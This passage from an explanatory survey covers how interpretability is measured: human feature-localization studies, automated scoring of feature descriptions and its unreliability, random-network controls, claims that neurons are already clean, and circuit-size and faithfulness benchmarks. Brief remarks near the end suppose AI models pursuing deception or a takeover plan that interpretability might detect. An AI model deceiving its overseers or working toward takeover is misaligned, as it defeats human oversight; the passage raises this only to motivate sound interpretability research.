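The strongest correlations in the table are with how concentrated a feature's activity is. The measure, called Hoyer sparsity, runs from 0 for a heatmap with the same value everywhere to 1 for a heatmap with a single active pixel:

H = (√n − sum of values / √(sum of squared values)) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels. For a heatmap of four pixels, two equally active and two inactive, H is (2 − 2/√2) / (2 − 1) = 0.59. The measure ignores position, so two active pixels at opposite corners give the same result as two side by side. A second measure, which gives better scores to heatmaps whose active pixels are grouped together, correlated more weakly with localizability and semanticity, and neither correlation was significant.

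Colin and colleagues suggest that people can focus on something definite, such as an object part, when a feature is active in one small area, but have to guess what several regions have in common when the feature is diffuse. DINOv3's training encourages local features, which may explain why its localizability is nearly nine points higher than DINOv2's.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. The paper describes the correlations of 0.91 and 0.99 as rank correlations, but neither value is possible for six models without ties. They are probably ordinary correlations, which a single extreme model can strongly influence. Localizability and concentration also depend on the same heatmap method, so flaws in it could affect both. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units. The paper also acknowledges that concentration may vary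 together with the last property in the table, how closely a model agrees with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. Six models are too few to separate the two.

### What the scores depend on

The localizability score treats the heatmap as the correct answer, but the heatmap is itself an explanation that might be wrong. Colin and colleagues made the heatmaps with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activity changes. When they used another method, HSIC, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 as the lowest-scoring model. People who clicked in the right place could therefore get a low score because of a poor heatmap. Others could get a high score by learning patterns specific to the heatmap method, since the examples they studied used the same method.

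The features also depend on the sparse autoencoder. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, and scored the features automatically. On a set of ImageNet photographs, SigLIP came first, second or third of the three models, depending on the autoencoder. Although these scores are not human judgments, they are a good reason to repeat the experiment with other autoencoders before treating the ranking as a property of the models.

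Using the last layer may have helped the supervised models. Their training pushes this layer to separate categories that people have already named, and the study selected features that helped to classify ImageNet's named categories. The foundation models might do better against the supervised models in earlier layers or on other kinds of images. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers and found that later ones were easier to interpret in the two CLIP models but not in most of the others.

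People who score perfectly on both tasks can locate and describe every feature, but they may still not know how the model combines them. Neither task tests simulatability. Colin and colleagues warn that a model with more interpretable features may still fail in new conditions. For example, a feature that responded to the mark in the invented X-ray model would probably score very well on both tasks.

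### From methods to models

In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), three of the same researchers argue that their field has spent more than a decade comparing explanation methods and has rarely asked whether models are becoming easier to understand. They propose comparing models in two ways. The first is to compare what the models represent, which existing tools can already do. The second, which is harder, is to find out whether the people who rely on a model can understand it, especially independent evaluators rather than experts confirming what they already expect. They insist that this "can only be measured, not inferred".

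The experiment with 377 participants is a start on the harder task, but they were members of the public looking at everyday photographs, not evaluators deciding whether to certify a medical system. The experiment also shows why researchers who compare models will still need to compare methods. Changing the heatmaps moved ViT-S from second place to fourth, although the models and the participants' clicks were the same.

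## Scoring descriptions of what a language model's parts respond to

Colin and colleagues needed 377 people to score features from six vision models. A sparse autoencoder can find tens of thousands of features in a single layer of a language model, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers now mostly leave the work to other language models. One model describes what a feature responds to, and another uses the description to predict when the feature will be active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the score. But an individual feature's score can change greatly when researchers repeat the test with different examples, and features from an untrained network can score about as well as features from a trained one.

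### From examples to a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method, automated interpretability, at OpenAI in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and record how active the feature is at each token.
2. Show an explainer model several texts in which the feature was most active, and have it describe in a sentence or two what they have in common.
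3. Give a scorer model the description and some texts, without the recorded activity, and have it predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports scores for all 307,200 neurons (single units) of GPT-2, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions and predict the neurons' activity from them. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly. A poor score can mean that a neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find one. GPT-4's limitations explain at least some of the poor scores, because scores rose when it had to generate counterexamples and revise its descriptions, and people wrote better descriptions than it did.

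The 2023 method requires predicting how active the feature is at every token, which takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed two scores, detection and fuzzing, that require less computation and only yes-or-no answers. Puri, Jain and colleagues added purity in 2025.

| Score | What the scorer model does | How researchers calculate the score | Score from guessing |
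|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is at each token | Correlation between predicted and actual activity | 0 |
| Detection | Decides which texts activate the feature | AUC or accuracy | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Sees texts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | AUC or accuracy | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept | Average precision, with texts ranked by the feature's activity | The share of texts that express the concept |

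Suppose an explainer describes a feature as "words about court cases". The scorer receives ten new texts that activate the feature and ten that do not, in random order. It picks nine as matching the description, and eight of those activate the feature. This gives 8 true positives, 2 false negatives, 1 false positive and 9 true negatives. Accuracy is 17/20 = 0.85. With yes-or-no answers, AUC is the average of recall (0.8) and the share of inactive texts correctly left out (0.9), which is also 0.85. F1 is 16/19 ≈ 0.84.

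Detection is a classification score, like F1, but it evaluates the description, not the language model's performance on its own task. The correct answer for each text is whether the feature was active, so the description can score 0.85 even if the language model gets every question about court cases wrong.

To compute purity, the researchers treat the scorer's ratings as the correct answers and the feature's activity as the classifier's output. The scorer rates each text 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers drop the unclear texts, rated 1. They then go down the list from the most active text to the least, note the precision each time they reach a text that expresses the concept, and average these values. If the first, second and fourth texts of five express it, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92. A feature that also responds strongly to something unrelated will have low purity.

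The choice of texts affects all of these scores. Descriptions based only on the texts that most strongly activate a feature tend to be short and specific, but they can miss what the feature does when it is less active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower simulation scores on random pieces of text than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating ones. The autoencoder's features still outscored the alternatives tested, especially in early layers.

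### Redrawing the examples

A feature's score is of little use if repeating the measurement gives a very different result. To find out how repeatable the four scores are, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested roughly 250 features from each of two language models, the small research model Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

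- **Text collection:** two collections of general text, Wikipedia, or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

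The variance between features is how much their typical scores differ. The variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes from one run to another. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Researchers conventionally call that good and anything below 0.5 poor. At an ICC of zero, a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

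| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A low ICC across text collections can be legitimate, because a feature for legal terms may have nothing to respond to in computer code. But scores also disagreed between the two collections of general text. Redrawing the examples should make little difference, yet no score was even moderately reliable when they were redrawn, and simulation and purity scores were not reliable at all. The slightly negative ICC values are compatible with zero. Fuzzing scores changed even when only the description's wording changed, so they partly reflect phrasing.

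Differences between descriptions are not the main cause of the variation in simulation scores. For one feature, the five draws produced almost identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. A scorer could get that score by recognising three of ten active texts and raising no false alarms.

Some of the instability in simulation may come from how van der Ben and colleagues ran it. The five draws had average simulation scores of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Averages over more than 200 features should differ by only a few hundredths if the draws differ only by chance, so something probably raised or lowered most features' scores together. Removing these shared shifts would not make the score reliable, because the published averages and standard deviations imply that the ICC would still be only about 0.12. Another possible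 problem is that the paper describes predictions for each token, but the prompt in its appendix requests one number per text. A correlation based on a handful of texts is much noisier than one based on hundreds of tokens.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of changing the sparse autoencoder's architecture, since the scores are often used to compare architectures. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attribute 59% of the variance to the draw and less than 7% to the architecture in their text, but 50% and 2% in their table. The draw matters far more in both versions. However, the percentages add up to 100% across only the five choices they varied, leaving out differences between features. The three architectures were also trained on the same model and data, so more varied autoencoders might have differed more.

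The largest difference between two architectures on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. If a paper reports one score from one draw, an apparent improvement in the autoencoder could therefore easily be noise.

The average score can stay nearly the same while the ranking of features changes almost completely. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another little or no more than they would by chance. Two random lists of ten from 239 features share fewer than one feature on average. When only the wording changed on Apertus-8B, the top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features. The ranking matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose features for closer study or for changing a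 model's behaviour.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and publishing a measure of stability with the scores. Averaging over draws would help, but it could require much more computation. If the ICC of detection is 0.18 for one draw, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws by the standard formula for averaged measurements.

Averages are more useful when the differences between networks are large. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used detection to test 100 neurons from a language model designed so that only a few neurons are active at once. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and classified 20 texts for each neuron. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary network that predicted new text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width. These gaps are many times larger than the shifts of 0.02 or 0.03 in average detection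 scores that van der Ben and colleagues found on Pythia-160M when they changed the draw or the text collection.

### Features from untrained networks

A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed this for heatmaps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and making a new heatmap for the same image. The random network has learned nothing, so its heatmap should look different. If it looks the same, the heatmap reflects the image or the method and cannot explain what the trained network learned. Some methods failed this test. A method that only outlined the ribs in a chest X-ray would also fail, however convincing its heatmaps looked, because it would produce the same ones for a trained network and a random one.

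Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to automated interpretability. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three untrained versions:

- the model as it was before training began;
- a model with random weights throughout, with the same average size and spread as the trained weights;
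- a model with random weights except in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token on the way in, and in the matching weights on the way out.

They also ran the trained model with a new random embedding every time a token appeared, so even the word "the" never had the same representation twice. This control should make the features impossible to describe.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of every version, using 100 million tokens of text for each. They sampled 100 features per autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the descriptions. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Detection gave similar results. The autoencoders also rebuilt the untrained models' activity about as well as the trained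 models' activity.

The control helps rule out a fault in the scorer, since the score fell when the input had no consistent structure. The fuzzing score did not distinguish trained models from untrained ones, but a performance metric would have, because the untrained models are very bad at predicting text. F1 has the opposite weakness, since it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

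One likely reason is that an untrained network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input, like the activity that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds, is a sum of directions d with strengths z, most of them zero:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Multiplying by a matrix of random weights W gives:

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + z₃(Wd₃) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few patterns are active with the same strengths, so an autoencoder may still find them. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random networks with such steps could preserve the structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they do not claim to know which effect matters more in language models.

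If this explanation is right, many of the untrained networks' features should be very simple, such as a feature that is active only at the word "the". Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and 2 bits if it is spread equally over four. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if features in later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the untrained models, it was usually lower and did not rise. A feature for one word gets a high score because it is easy to describe. A feature for sarcasm might score lower, even though it is far more informative about what the model learned.

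Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. The control had the highest entropy because its features were active on unrelated tokens, so a high value can mean either an abstract feature or a meaningless one. Heap and colleagues therefore present entropy as a supplement to the usual scores and recommend routinely comparing results with those from untrained models.

Other results are more favourable to automated interpretability. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that it clearly separated trained single-layer language models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for the smallest untrained models, but the gap between trained and untrained models narrowed as the models grew, which is a bad sign for using the method on much larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models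 than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be unusual because many of its concepts are rare words, so the input already has the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or tied to one symbol.

The experiment also does not show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. Heap and colleagues say that some features clearly come from learning, and that an autoencoder may accurately describe the little that an untrained network does. They conclude that a high average score is not enough evidence of learned features. Later work has raised doubts about the autoencoders themselves. Van der Ben and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares autoencoders with random baselines, as evidence that autoencoders with good technical scores can find only a small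 share of the true features.

### The claim that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original method at OpenAI, now thinks that most neurons in large language models can be understood without a sparse autoencoder. In October 2026 Cammarata published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, for the interpretability company Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its central estimate in *I Can See Everything*. The estimate comes from "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, an open model. By this estimate, about 90% of the "neuron poles" do a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Around 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata cannot yet explain the other 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

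The poles are apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. If so, the share of whole neurons with one main job on each side could be lower than 90%, and would be 81% if the two sides were independent.

Cammarata proposes that neurons seem to respond to unrelated things mainly because of "recursive generalization" rather than superposition. In recursive generalization, a neuron starts with one pattern and branches into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron in an early vision model was a standard example of superposition because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's new explanation, that both contain a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded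 shapes have the opposite effect.

A description of what a neuron responds to is more convincing when it leads to a test that could have failed. One neuron in a leading language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded text and some Bengali. The strings decoded to "pr" words, which would be unlikely if the mixture were arbitrary. The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is weaker evidence that a neuron has a single function, because someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted that it would respond to "do it yourself".

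According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the network from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of the network's neurons. With a sample of 500, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The network had not changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard for what counts as interpretable, or both.

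The figures are hard to compare because the 2023 scores measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activity, whereas the new categories are based on how many main functions a neuron has. A neuron can have one main function even if its description misses many of the cases in which the neuron is active. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

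Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow. The older view is still current in the field, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, includes superposition among the core hypotheses of this kind of research.

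The ordinary networks tested in *Sparse Transformer* also seem to contradict Cammarata, because their neurons had detection scores of only 0.565 to 0.667. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the neurons' descriptions using only the texts that activated them most, and Cammarata argues that weak tools made neurons' responses look more confused than they are, and that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Detection scores for a random sample of Qwen3-32B's neurons would be a fairer test, provided that the new texts activated the neurons weakly as well as strongly and the researchers repeated the sampling. Running the same audit on a copy with random weights would show how much of the 90% depends on learning.

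Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron passed. Hindustan Times reports that he worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. For instance, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Scoring neurons one at a time cannot rule this out, because the danger would come from the combination.

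## Measuring a network by the size of its smallest working circuit

Researchers can study how neurons work together by looking for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to carry out a given task. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with most of their connections missing, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, and used the circuits' sizes to measure how interpretable the model was. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Later experiments suggest that a small circuit can misrepresent how the full network does the task.

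### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others through learned numbers called weights. A weight of zero is the same as no connection. Gao and colleagues started with a dense network and, during training, kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the finished models, each neuron has only a few connections, so spreading one concept over many neurons should be harder.

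The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by two of OpenAI's larger models. Some of that code was deliberately simple and repetitive. In most of the 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a line of code. For example, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested.

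### Pruning to a target loss

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues switched off parts of the model by ablation. They replaced a part's activity with its average over the training text, so that it no longer carried information about the current input. The parts, or nodes, are very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. A learning procedure chose which nodes to keep by minimising

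task loss + c × number of nodes kept

This works much like the penalty for each rule in CORELS. The task loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct continuation. Gao and colleagues adjusted the number of nodes until the loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. A model that gave each of two answers a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

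The model's score for the task is the number of edges in the circuit, which are the non-zero weights connecting the remaining nodes, and a lower score is better. The score reflects the smallest circuit the search found, but a smaller one may exist. Gao and colleagues tuned the search with 256 pruning runs for each model and task, and sometimes still had to remove unnecessary nodes by hand. A better search could therefore improve a model's score without changing the model.

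### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and must close the string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes four steps:

1. One channel is active at a single opening quote, and another at a double one.
2. Two neurons combine these signals. One detects a quote of either kind, and the other distinguishes the two kinds.
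3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
4. The copied signal raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

Suppose the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for any other token. If the head puts 90% of its weight on the opening quote, it copies +0.9 or −0.9, and the sign determines the answer.

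The circuit still does the task when the rest of the model is switched off, and the full model fails at it without the circuit's few edges. Those edges are therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, at least under this kind of ablation.

The circuit for nested lists is more complicated, but its description led to a successful prediction. One channel's activity represents the depth of nesting, and the model averages this activity over the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. This happened in the full model and in dense models of similar ability, so the description meets the requirement of Lee and colleagues that an interpretation be predictive. The description is still incomplete, because it covers six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network and leaves out other parts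 of the circuit with another 1,217 edges.

### What small circuits cost

Gao and colleagues plotted circuit size against capability, measured by how well each model predicted code in general. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models had a better trade-off, with smaller circuits at the same capability. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

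This is direct evidence of a tradeoff between explainability and efficiency in neural networks. A large enough sparse model can match a small dense one and have simpler circuits, but it takes more computation to train and use. Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. One common processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, compared with about 60 trillion otherwise. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

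The 16-fold difference probably exaggerates how much easier the sparse circuits are to understand. Pruning removes nodes, not individual edges, so a dense circuit keeps nearly every possible connection between its remaining nodes. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense network has 100 edges and a sparse one might have 20. Someone reading the dense circuit has to deal with all 100, but many may be too weak to matter.

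Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison this way on three tasks involving simple English sentences. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Circuit size also conflicts with another possible measure of interpretability, which is how close nodes are to being simply on or off. Such nodes are easier to explain than nodes whose exact strength matters. Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much worse the circuit performed. In models with the same total number of weights, having fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but generally made their nodes harder to reduce to two values.

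### How much of the behaviour a circuit recovers

Gao and colleagues fixed the circuit's loss and measured its size. Most other researchers start with a circuit and measure its faithfulness, meaning the share of the full network's behaviour that it recovers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

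Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a specified wrong one, and the "empty" network is the one with every part ablated. If m is 5.0 for the full network, 1.0 for the empty one and 4.6 for the circuit, then f = (4.6 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.90.

The same circuit can get very different scores depending on the method used to measure it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the most studied circuit in language models, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for "Mary". Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

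One reason is that ablation methods remove different information. Zero ablation sets a part's activity to zero, which removes all the information it carries. Mean ablation replaces the activity with its average over similar sentences, which removes only the information that varies between them. If a part signals in every one of these sentences that the next word should be a name, the average preserves that signal, so the circuit must include the part under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

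They demonstrated this on a tiny network whose algorithm they knew because a program had written its weights. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. It belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation, but not when its activity was replaced with activity from another input. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but they recovered the other circuit perfectly.

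The result also depends on whether the test damages parts or restores them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when parts work in a chain, damaging each one in turn identifies them all, but restoring them one at a time in a damaged network identifies only the last.

The score can even depend on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full network's preferences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, which gives a score of 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, and these percentages average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit. They also found large differences between individual sentences, so the circuit matched the network on average but not on many of the sentences.

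### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods under fixed conditions on four tasks: completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. They used the same ablation for every method, replacing the original activity with activity from a specified altered input, as in activation patching.

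Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between f and 1 over this range, so zero is perfect. A second score averages f, so it rewards circuits for leaving out parts that hurt performance. The table gives distances for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
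|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution, mean ablation | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Edge attribution, altered input | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients, altered input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients, altered input | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
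| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The attribution methods quickly estimate the effect of patching each part of the network. Integrated gradients refine the estimate by repeating it at several points between the original and altered inputs. This version, applied to edges, did best on average across the models and tasks. Methods that choose whole nodes did worse, because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. Information flow routes follow similarities between the signals that parts send and receive, without any intervention. They did slightly worse than randomly chosen edges on two of the five tasks.

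Attribution with the altered input beats attribution with mean ablation throughout the table, but the benchmark also uses the altered input to score the circuits. Mueller and colleagues say this advantage is expected. They also tested the methods on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the right edges highest. On that network, mean ablation did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.73 for the altered input. Patching every edge separately, which had the best distance for GPT-2 on the names task, had an AUC of only 0.28. Using fewer examples may have lowered its AUC, but a good distance does not guarantee that a method has found the true circuit.

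The distance also barely reflects how well a method does on very small circuits, because every percentage point of circuit size counts equally. If circuits with up to 1% of the edges recovered nothing, that would add only about 0.01 to the score. A method could therefore do very well on the benchmark without finding any circuit as small as those Gao and colleagues describe.

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a network represents a particular concept, such as the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question. On this test, sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues similarly found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. Both results give some support to Cammarata's preference for studying neurons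 directly, though a circuit can have few neurons even if each has several functions.

An open competition based on the benchmark produced better methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods, or filtering out parts whose effects were unstable, worked particularly well.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose two parts of a network share no components, and each produces the right answer on its own. Both are then fully faithful circuits by the usual score. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

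Larger networks have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. In one experiment, zero ablation and replacement with activity from another input gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

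*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis, each of which a researcher could defend, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This suggests that they are not just different descriptions of the same computation. The paper is about explanations that companies file with regulators. A company could choose the analysis that gives the explanation it prefers, as with the three scores for loan refusals.

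### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Drori's experiments are the most direct challenge to using circuit size as a measure. One used a nonsensical task in which the correct next word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The corresponding sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes, so size did distinguish the two tasks. But 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour that the full model presumably does not have.

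Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only pairs of names with opposite genders. A circuit could then get the right answer by choosing the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 89% of the time on such pairs and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and almost always failed when both names had the same gender.

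Like F1, the pruning loss depends only on outputs, so it could not distinguish the two rules on the prompts used for pruning. Drori also found nodes that responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

These results may not apply fully to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation over the whole training text. Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it a circuit needed about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". Choosing the ablation that gives the smallest circuits can therefore make a model look more interpretable while making the explanation less faithful. Drori criticizes the pruning method and does not settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

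A reader of Drori's post suggested that pruning can succeed by switching off important nodes whose effects cancel out. The reader proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit would pass only if it worked for every choice the adversary could find.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not strict enough. Causal scrubbing, a stronger test, would replace each supposedly irrelevant node's activity with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just the average. It would also require values that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable. Their circuits do not fully pass this test. Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so progress has to be measured with weaker ones.

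### From toy tasks to frontier models

Choosing a quotation mark is far simpler than the behaviour people most want to understand in advanced AI systems. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum summary of the paper (2025), asked how the method would scale to things like the high-level goals behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

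Gao and colleagues say they cannot use the method to train a frontier model or explain one completely. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if all goes well, and accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. They mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, released in 2020. If sparse and dense models share common circuit patterns, studying the smaller model would show researchers what to look for in larger ones.

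There is some evidence that sparse and dense models share patterns. They tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and the long-list trick worked on both. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translated activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest using bridges to study one important kind of behaviour in a large model, such as deception, instead of trying to explain everything it does.

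A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that anyone could fully understand a capable model, even with better tools, because models absorb so much of the world's detail that one person cannot hold all of it. Explaining one behaviour at a time avoids that problem, but requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. This is difficult because networks can compensate when a part is removed.

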